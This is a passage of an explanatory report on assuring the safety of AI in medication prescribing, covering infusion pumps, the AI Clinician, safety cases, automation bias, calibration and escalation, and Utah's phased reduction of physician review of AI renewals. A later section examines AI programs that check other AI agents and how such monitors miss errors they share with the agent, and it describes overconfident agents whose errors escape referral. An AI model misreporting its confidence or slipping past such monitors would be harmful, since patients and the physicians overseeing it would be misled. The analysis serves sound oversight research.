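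*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) maps 38 activities involved in giving a drug by infusion, from ordering the drug to recording that the patient received it. For the FRAM analysis, a group that included nurses, doctors, pharmacists and safety specialists held roughly monthly meetings and workshops between September 2018 and May 2019.

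Ideally, a nurse works from a written prescription. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order aloud while treating the patient and write it down afterwards. A nurse may also see what a patient needs before the doctor does and ask for the order. Furniss and colleagues found that the thoroughness of double checks also varied, and that staff sometimes used a drip site that showed early signs of infection. They treated these departures, which could help or harm the patient, as ways of coping with conflicting demands.

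Habli and colleagues use the example of a spoken order to show how automation could cause harm. A pump that refused to start without an electronic prescription would enforce the written procedure but could delay a drug the patient urgently needed. Testing the pump's dosing algorithm would not reveal this hazard.

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people between May and November 2019: four former intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked on regulation or standards. The interviewees discussed a scenario in which a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis needed insulin. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump and adjusts it. In the automated version, the pump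 checks barcodes and programs itself. In the autonomous version, the pump also measures blood sugar continuously and changes the dose within set limits.

Many participants expected automation to reduce errors and save time, but one nurse thought it would save her only seconds. She adjusts the pumps while assessing the patient, so adjusting them also gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong. Other staff worried about losing the skills they would need if the pump failed. One asked whether the pump would keep raising the dose if it had reached its planned maximum and the patient's blood sugar still wasn't falling, and when it would call somebody. Another nurse asked whether "well the pump didn't tell me" would be a good enough explanation to give a coroner after a death.

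The project produced six recommendations rather than numerical limits for a pump. Under the two most relevant to design, developers should analyse hazards across the whole course of care and design for handovers between clinicians and machines and for variation in how people work. The others cover the patient's relationship with staff, training that preserves clinical skills, new specialist roles and regulation. For the insulin pump, reasonable requirements based on these findings would include a safe way to act on an urgent spoken order, an alarm when repeated increases have no effect, and a display that shows a nurse what the pump has done and why.

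Nobody in the study used an autonomous pump, and all the staff and patients came from one hospital. The interviews are therefore good evidence of hazards that a developer should investigate, but they can't show how often those hazards would cause harm.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the program learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It sorts each patient's condition in each four-hour period into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. In the original version, the reward depended on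 whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

Doctors disagree on how to treat sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single blood-pressure target for all patients with sepsis no longer seems appropriate, and that the balance between fluid and vasopressors is still disputed. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore couldn't mark each recommendation as right or wrong. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, they asked clinical experts to help define four situations in which a particular decision would be clearly dangerous, then counted how often clinicians had made those decisions in 984,269 data points from past patients.

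| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with that condition | Share with the unsafe decision by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

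In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician recommended the unsafe decision significantly less often than clinicians made it. In the fourth, where patients seemed to need fluid, the difference could have been due to chance.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, chosen by trial and error. Across the four situations, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original program recommended 20,079 and the retrained one recommended 18,929. The estimated value of the program's treatment fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians scored 0. Some fall was inevitable because the new score subtracts the penalties. Festor and colleagues conclude that they made the program safer without substantially weakening it.

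The improvement was modest, since the retrained program still recommended 88 unsafe decisions for every 100 unsafe decisions clinicians had made. A penalty makes a program less likely to choose an action but doesn't rule it out. Separate software could block the maximum vasopressor dose whenever blood pressure was high, but some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure. A strict block could harm them, like the block on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic.

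The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. Some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably dying, and others were well enough for doctors to tolerate it. The records often don't include the reason for not treating it. Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients fared worse after the decisions they classed as unsafe. They also reported the retraining results on the training data, whereas verification under AMLAS uses data the developers have not seen. Their study did not cover two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in real use.

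Later work has looked at how doctors respond to the program. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a study in which researchers watched 40 doctors use an AI system of this kind in a simulated intensive-care unit to learn what makes them trust or question its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how AI suggestions affect the doses doctors prescribe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts York's AMLAS method to programs that learn from rewards, though its example is a delivery vehicle.

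None of this shows that the AI Clinician could treat patients by itself. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI for sepsis treatment still comes from past records and that unsupervised use will need stronger evidence.

### A short safety case for a renewal agent

Here is how such a case could look for an agent that renews amlodipine. The main claim is that its patients face no greater risk of serious harm than similar patients who renew through their usual clinic. The context is adults in Utah with high blood pressure and an unchanged dose, one version of the agent, and a physician on duty to take referrals. The argument has five premises:

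1. The agent accepts only suitable patients.
2. It sees the data it needs.
3. It escalates unsafe requests to a physician.
4. Somebody catches the remaining errors in time.
5. Any change that could affect safety triggers a new assessment.

To support the premise about suitable patients, the developer needs medical evidence that renewal without an appointment is low-risk for the group the agent accepts. It also needs tests in which people outside that group apply, to check whether the agent rejects them. The premise fails if a patient has become pregnant since her last prescription and the agent accepts her because it never asked or because she misunderstood the question.

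To show that the agent has the data it needs, a pharmacist could take full medication histories from a sample of patients and compare them with the agent's data. The sample should include people who use several pharmacies or have just left hospital, because their records are most likely to have gaps. Some information may not exist anywhere. For example, a patient who hasn't measured her blood pressure for a year can't tell the agent whether her blood pressure drug is working.

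Tests of escalation need to include requests that a careful physician would refuse, repeated several times and mixed with ordinary ones. *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tests medication safety in simulated consultations, lists more realistic scenarios among the advances needed before clinical use. Qi and colleagues recommend that agents stop and refer a case when they are uncertain, but they also list overconfidence among the risks. Fixed rules are therefore safer for known dangers. For example, a rule can send every report of fainting to a physician however confident the model is, though the referral still fails if no physician answers it.

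To test how well the pharmacist or physician catches errors that the agent misses, the developer could plant wrong renewals among real ones, with someone ready to stop them, and count how many the pharmacist or physician finds. The time available depends on the error. If the patient still has two weeks of tablets, a check within a few days could prevent harm, but if the patient starts a wrong dose tonight, the pharmacist must catch it today.

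The premise about changes needs a list of the changes that require testing, including changes other than new models, and records showing that the tests were done before release. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions and found that deployment conditions, such as the evidence supplied and how it was retrieved, affected every safety measure more than the model family did. Radiology questions differ greatly from renewals, but the result is a good reason to retest an agent after its developer changes the records it can search. The premise can also fail if the model's supplier, the agent's developer and the state each expect someone else to do the testing. Ryan and colleagues propose diagrams that show who is responsible for each safety task, which would expose that gap.

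The premises depend on each other. Suppose the agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are unsafe to renew. The agent has the data it needs for 900 of the unsafe requests and escalates 95% of those, but it approves all 100 with missing data:

wrong renewals = (0.05 × 900) + 100 = 145

If pharmacists usually catch a third of wrong renewals, an assessor might expect about 97 to reach patients. But a pharmacist who sees the same incomplete record can catch only errors that the record reveals:

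errors that reach patients = (2/3 × 45) + 100 = 130

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the developer should put its effort into giving the agent more complete data. Complete data would reduce the errors reaching patients to about 33 with the present agent, whereas 100 would still reach them if the agent escalated every unsafe request it already had the data to recognise.

### Objections to safety cases

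The people who write a safety case usually want their system approved, so they have a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. They can end up with a persuasive document that does little to make the system safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan brought to public attention. Independent verification helps, as does an assessor who is paid to find faults. An assessor of the amlodipine case could begin by questioning the assumption that physicians notice every wrong renewal, since the main figures depend on it.

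Critics also point out that nobody has strong evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote AMLAS, support safety cases but accept this criticism. They say industries adopt the practice because it seems sensible. A safety case is a good way to expose weak reasoning, but its existence is not evidence that a system is safe.

A safety case can also miss hazards that nobody listed. Festor and colleagues did not include giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure among their four situations, but named it as a hazard for future work. A program could pass all four tests and still make that mistake. York therefore requires a separate argument that the search for hazards was thorough, showing who took part and how they looked. The spoken orders in intensive care are an example of what such a search can find. A developer cannot prove that the list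 of hazards is complete, so it also needs to collect reports of unexpected harm and update the list.

After an update, a safety case may rely on tests of a version that is no longer in use. Habli and colleagues say that a safety case should be a living argument that people revise as evidence arrives. A structured argument is easier to revise than a file of reports, because the developer can see which claims depend on the model. After a model update, the developer may need to repeat tests of the interview but still be able to rely on evidence that separate software enforces the drug list. Some developers whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed suggested agreeing with the regulator in advance on a range of minor changes that would not need fresh approval. The developer would still need tests to show that a change was minor.

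### What the BIG argument adds

Habli and colleagues call their approach BIG because it is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. It puts the technical argument about a model inside an argument about the whole system, which in turn sits inside an argument about ethics. For a renewal agent, the technical argument would cover both the general-purpose language model and the parts built for renewals. The system argument would cover pharmacists, physicians, staffing, and what happens when the agent goes outside its operating limits.

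The ethical argument is about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's choices are fairly distributed. If the agent works well for patients who write fluent English but often misunderstands those who don't, its average error rate could be low while the second group gets most of the harm and little of the convenience. The developer would have to justify this imbalance or correct it, perhaps by offering those patients a prompt call with a clinician.

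Some safety improvements also raise ethical problems. Access to a patient's full medical record would help the agent find a missing diagnosis, but would also expose psychiatric notes unrelated to amlodipine. Habli and colleagues want developers to discuss such choices openly with the people they affect, but concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. Their approach can make a developer explain why the agent reads the whole record, but it can't determine how much privacy a patient should give up for a safer renewal.

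## Human approval before the agent acts

Prior review, in which a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect, is meant to catch an agent's errors. It protects the patient only if the clinician would notice a wrong decision and stop it. Utah began its renewal programme with prior review, and European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

### What makes an approval a real check

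Suppose an agent proposes to renew apixaban, a blood thinner, for a man of 78, and a physician has to click "approve" or "refuse". Her click is a real check only if she has five things:

- Information: she can see his latest kidney test and his own words about bleeding, as well as the agent's summary.
- Time: if she has to clear 60 requests an hour, she has one minute for each, including opening the record.
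- Skill: she knows when poor kidney function makes his usual dose unsafe.
- Independence: she reaches her own view of the facts instead of looking for reasons to agree with the agent.
- Power to refuse: if approving takes one click and refusing takes ten minutes of forms, she will probably approve some renewals that she has doubts about.

If any one of these is missing, the approval can be worthless. The San Francisco nurse who doubted the dose of 38½ tablets had the power to refuse it, but the only information she could get quickly came from the order that contained the error.

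"Human oversight" can also mean a veto, where the agent acts unless somebody objects in time, or escalation, where the agent refers only some cases to a person. The difference is clearest when the physician is called away for an hour:

| Arrangement | Renewals the physician is meant to see | What happens while she is away |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | All of them | Every renewal waits |
| Veto | All of them | Every renewal goes ahead once the time to object runs out |
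| Escalation | Those the agent refers | Referred renewals wait and the rest go ahead |

A shortage of physicians delays treatment if the agent must wait for approval, but lets errors through if the agent acts unless a physician vetoes its decision. With a veto, the records may look the same as if a physician had examined every case and agreed. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm analysed laboratory results and prescribed a drug to stop donor cells attacking transplant patients, and physicians could veto its prescriptions.

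### Accepting wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. For example, a physician approving renewals could fail to order a blood test because the agent never mentioned it.

Pharmacists are the last professional check on many renewals. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of dispensed tablets with reference images and accept or reject each one. Each pharmacist made 100 decisions with AI advice and 100 without. Half saw only whether the AI had found a match on features such as colour and imprint. The others also saw a chart of its confidence. The AI was normally right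 more than 98% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79% to study its errors.

The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Tablets and advice | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
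| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Even without AI, the pharmacists accepted nearly one in five wrong drugs, although they could see both pictures and knew to look for mismatches. A safety case that assumes a pharmacist will catch almost every error needs better evidence than the pharmacist's qualifications.

Lester and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that showing the program's confidence protected pharmacists from wrong advice to accept a drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group made 30 decisions, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two correct answers (23 versus 25). The results for wrong advice to reject a drug are more reliable because each group made 240 decisions. That advice made pharmacists less accurate whether or not they saw the program's confidence.

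Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors harmed performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

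That trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its starting level. The review also reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to verify, and that explanations from the machine don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. For a renewal, showing the kidney result next to the proposed dose may therefore help more than a paragraph from the agent justifying the dose.

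Experienced clinicians are less likely than inexperienced ones to follow wrong advice, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

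Warnings shown alongside AI advice can improve physicians' assessments. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained three deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating its answer to each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial doesn't isolate the traffic light's effect, because every physician in that group also saw the benchmark accuracy.

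Another way to protect a reviewer's independence is to hide the machine's answer until she has made her own decision. Studies of this approach have had mixed results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their minds. In the paper's own experiment, 50 pharmacists lost slightly more trust in a program when it wrongly challenged a correct decision than when it showed the same wrong advice from the start. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show which order catches more errors.

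### Ignoring correct alerts

Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct output from a machine. Doctors override most drug warnings, but many of those warnings are pointless, so a better measure of this error than the override rate is how often people dismiss correct alerts.

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from what the caller and dispatcher had said. If the probability passed a threshold, the program triggered an alert for the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomly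 hid the alert in about half of the calls that triggered one.

Across 169,049 calls, the program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. Among confirmed arrests that the program had flagged, they recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with a visible alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest whether or not they saw an alert.

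One reason is that the alerts had little room to improve recognition. The comparison included only arrests that the program had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without an alert. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because it would have taken the rate above 100%. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from two points worse to seven points better, so the trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless.

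The alerts were also usually wrong. Only 17.8% were for a real cardiac arrest, whereas 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions were correct. Waiting for more evidence after an alert was sensible on average, but in real arrests it lost the time the program could have saved. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared when it was visible, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

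Dispatchers also could not easily judge which alerts to believe. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the program did not explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues say that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that the program needs better specificity to make its alerts more relevant.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 for each extra arrest. A service might therefore do better to send an ambulance automatically and let the dispatcher cancel it, instead of waiting for approval, but this could harm other patients if the service has no ambulances to spare. The program would also need to be more dependable, because overloaded servers limited it to three quarters of the calls. Counting the unprocessed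 calls, it would have recognised about 64% of arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did.

Later studies of doctors have found a similar gap between how well a program performs alone and how much it improves a person's work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The gap may not be permanent, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more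 when they are trained in AI or when the program is part of a collaborative workflow.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that emergency dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call.

Automation bias and alert fatigue can both arise because people reasonably judge a machine's next answer by how often it has been right. They accept the rare wrong renewal from an agent that is right 99% of the time, and hesitate over the rare correct alert from a program that is usually wrong. Telling reviewers to pay more attention is unlikely to change this for long. They need a way to tell the unusual cases from the rest, which is the purpose of escalation.

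### What prescribers want from an agent

For *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco and colleagues used an anonymous online questionnaire to ask 136 US prescribers about AI agents that issue prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. Three quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and 86% already used AI at work.

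Few of the clinicians supported letting an agent handle prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for complex patients. Support was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for any new prescription. Utah's list includes both blood thinners and common blood-pressure tablets, which these clinicians would probably put in different risk groups.

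The survey then described an agent that stops and refers a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. It asked respondents how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. The question had no option for people who opposed AI prescribing altogether, and many of them may have chosen this answer, so the 67.4% can't be read as the share who would permit AI prescribing with the mechanism.

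The clinicians also rated the safety of two agents on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never refers cases. The average was 3.71 for an agent with reliable confidence scores and 2.06 for one with unreliable scores. They therefore considered a bad referral mechanism worse than none, perhaps because clinicians would rely on it. No single body had majority support for setting the level at which an agent must refer a case, but only 5.3% wanted the AI company to do it.

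Clinicians want different information about a referred case depending on why the agent is uncertain. In a scenario where several drugs were reasonable and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. In a scenario where the agent's training data included few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the summary of options and 46.9% wanted only the clinical data.

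LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent should give no recommendation in the second scenario, because it has no sound basis for one and the clinician might follow it anyway. The studies of automation bias support that concern. But the clinicians were split, and an agent would first have to work out which kind of uncertainty it faced. A real case can involve both kinds, for example when a patient with a rare disease has several reasonable treatments.

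The last questions were about blame. In each of four scenarios, an agent had prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. The clinicians rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient each were.

When the agent had neither referred the case nor shown its confidence, the clinicians put more responsibility on the three organisations than on the two individuals. They blamed the organisations slightly more, by 0.29 points, when the agent had been highly confident than when it had not. LaRocco and colleagues think the respondents saw confident errors as the more serious design failure. The opposite result might seem more natural, since an agent with low confidence should have escalated the case.

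Respondents put more of the blame on the clinician when the agent had referred the case and the clinician had agreed with the agent, especially if the agent's confidence had been low. Average blame was still higher for organisations than for individuals. However, the individual average combines the clinician with the patient, who got the least blame in every scenario, so it understates how responsible respondents thought the clinician was.

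In written comments, some respondents said they would not use AI if they had to take the blame for its mistakes. One wrote that clinicians keep track of when patients are due for a visit by signing refill requests, and would lose that reminder if an agent handled the requests. A developer who automates the approval would have to replace the reminder.

The survey is good evidence of what one group of clinicians would accept, but it can't show that an agent with these features is safe, because nobody used one. LaRocco and colleagues say such an agent would be more like a closely supervised advice tool than an autonomous prescriber.

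### Escalation depends on calibration

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewal requests. It is 99% confident in 900 of its decisions and 80% confident in the other 100, and it refers any decision below 95% to a physician. If it is calibrated:

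wrong decisions that go ahead = 0.01 × 900 = 9

wrong decisions referred = 0.20 × 100 = 20

The physician sees a tenth of the cases and more than two thirds of the errors. Now suppose that the agent is overconfident, and that only 95% of the decisions it rates at 99% are right:

wrong decisions that go ahead = 0.05 × 900 = 45

Five times as many errors now reach pharmacies, but the physician still gets 100 referrals and has no sign that anything is wrong. To find the fault, somebody has to check decisions that the agent did not refer. A reviewer who caught every error in a random sample of 200 such decisions would find, on average, about two with the calibrated agent and ten with the overconfident one.

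Overconfidence is a realistic worry. LaRocco and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident. They also cite a 2021 study of four widely cited medical models in use, none of which could decline to answer.

Confidence scores have to separate likely errors from safe decisions as well as being calibrated. In the calibrated example, the agent is right in 971 of 1,000 cases. If the agent instead gave every decision a confidence of 97.1%, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but it would never refer a case, and all 29 errors would go ahead.

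Good calibration across all drugs, like a low average error rate, can hide a problem with one drug, so a developer should test calibration separately for each high-risk drug.

Even a well-calibrated agent can be confidently wrong if a patient leaves out an important fact, so some drugs may still need a fixed rule that sends every request for them to a physician.

### Programs that check other programs

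A second program could review every decision without getting tired. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests a system modelled on how hospital staff pass difficult cases upward. One program picks the specialists a case needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist, and another assigns language-model agents with those roles to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to pass the case up. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision, and the system can also request human review.

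The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. On one about medical triage, it scored 62.0% using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. On the benchmark where the researchers tested removing agents, removing those in the first tier reduced safety the most. Putting the most capable models in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, probably because an error that the first tier misses may never reach the others.

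In a test with a smaller model, a triage case cost about a third of a cent and took 23 seconds, compared with two seconds for one model answering alone. That delay matters little for a prescription renewal but is too long for a cardiac arrest.

Kim and colleagues also tested the system on 20 triage cases with six doctors. The system got eight right alone and 12 after feedback from doctors, and the feedback never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The doctors averaged 51.8% alone, which suggests that many of the cases had more than one defensible answer. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether human review was necessary, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. The test is weak evidence that the system would make patients safer, because feedback corrected only four answers.

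The system requested human review more often when the final agent's confidence was higher, mainly in cases it had rated high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues see this as a strength, and it is sensible to involve a person when an error could be fatal. But the requests were therefore not a good guide to when confidence was low. The second tier also rejected 15% of the cases passed up to it, and the third rejected about 30%, so a mistaken rejection could keep a dangerous case from more expert review.

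A second program adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues warn that this could happen when agents share an underlying model. A "pharmacist" and a "cardiologist" that are the same model with different instructions may both classify a dangerous drug combination as safe, and their agreement would look like two separate opinions. Programs from different companies can also make the same mistakes if they learned from the same faulty source or read the same incomplete record.

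Testing a checker on errors planted by researchers can hide weaknesses that it shares with the agent. Ghafouri's test of AI judges also used planted errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of planted errors but, because of these shared weaknesses, only half of the agent's own. Of 100 wrong renewals, 50 would get past it, but the test would lead the developer to expect ten. A developer therefore also needs to collect the agent's own mistakes, as judged by physicians, and measure how many the checker catches.

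Using different models should help. In the trial with 72 physicians, the traffic light showed the average rating of three language models from different families. The trial is some evidence that such ratings help people catch errors, at least when the errors are deliberate. But if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could turn green and reassure a physician who had been about to object, much as the barcode scan reassured the nurse in San Francisco.

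Giving the checker different information may help more than using a different model. For renewals, the agent relies on the interview and the photograph of the bottle, while a checker could read pharmacy records of what the patient has collected, so it might catch a new antibiotic that the patient forgot to mention. Fixed rules can cover the most dangerous drug combinations, and they would still work if every language model involved had learned the same wrong fact.

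## Utah's stepwise reduction of physician review

Utah plans to have physicians check fewer of the AI agent's renewals as evidence of its reliability accumulates. This would save physicians a lot of time, but it is safe only if the renewals they check early on are representative of the ones nobody will check later.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, which he takes for high blood pressure. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic, his request goes through these steps:

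1. Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. He can ask for a physician at any point.
2. He opens an account and an outside company verifies his identity, so that he can't collect extra supplies through several accounts.
3. He photographs the label on his medicine. The program checks that the name is his and reads the drug and dose.
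4. The program checks Surescripts for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
5. It asks how he takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any tests he was supposed to have.
6. It recommends a renewal or refers him to a physician. It must refer him if his case falls outside the guidelines, if his information conflicts, or if the drug may be harming him.
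7. While prior review lasts, a physician licensed in Utah checks the recommendation before the renewal goes to his pharmacy.

If the program can't read the label or match the name at the third step, the patient gets a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. The agreement doesn't require the program to refer the patient to a physician, even if the patient has only two tablets left. Doctronic should count these patients separately, because a physician who reviews only completed requests won't see their cases.

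A patient can renew each drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by video. Since signing the agreement, the state has removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) from the list of 192 permitted drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### The phases of review

The agreement sets out three phases:

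- **Phase one:** physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to a pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses the referred cases every quarter and reviews patients' outcomes every year.

The state has lengthened phase one. The signed agreement set it at the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a March commentary, gave the same number. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state's published answers now confirm that phase one requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group. The AI office must also approve the move to phase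 two. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase one will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions.

For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

The agreement doesn't set a deadline for those reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that they must happen soon after the prescription goes out. The deadline should depend on the drug. A week's delay would probably not harm most people on lisinopril, but a patient who is bleeding while taking apixaban could die in that time.

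Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and the programme could continue only if the AI office extended it.

### The other pilots

Utah has approved three more pilots in which AI handles prescriptions. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, August AI's agent renews maintenance medicines for adults in stable health, and Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to people who may never have used them. The state announced the August AI and Nolla pilots on 5 October 2026, along with one from Expect Fitness, whose software plans pelvic-floor exercises and doesn't prescribe drugs.

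The details in this table come from the Doctronic agreement, a summary of the Legion agreement by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026):

| Company | What the AI may authorise | What physicians check before issue | What they check afterwards |
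|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs, except controlled drugs and antipsychotics | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a random monthly sample |
| August AI | Renewals of maintenance drugs, except controlled drugs | All renewals at first | Renewals in later phases |
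| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly, then at least 10% a month |

Nolla's app has the hardest task, because it has to identify the condition and choose a treatment, but it has the shortest period of prior review. The main justification for the shorter period is that the drugs are low-risk. Nolla's chief executive said the most likely side effects were redness, dryness and peeling. That seems reasonable for the creams, but the physicians also need to check whether the patient has acne.

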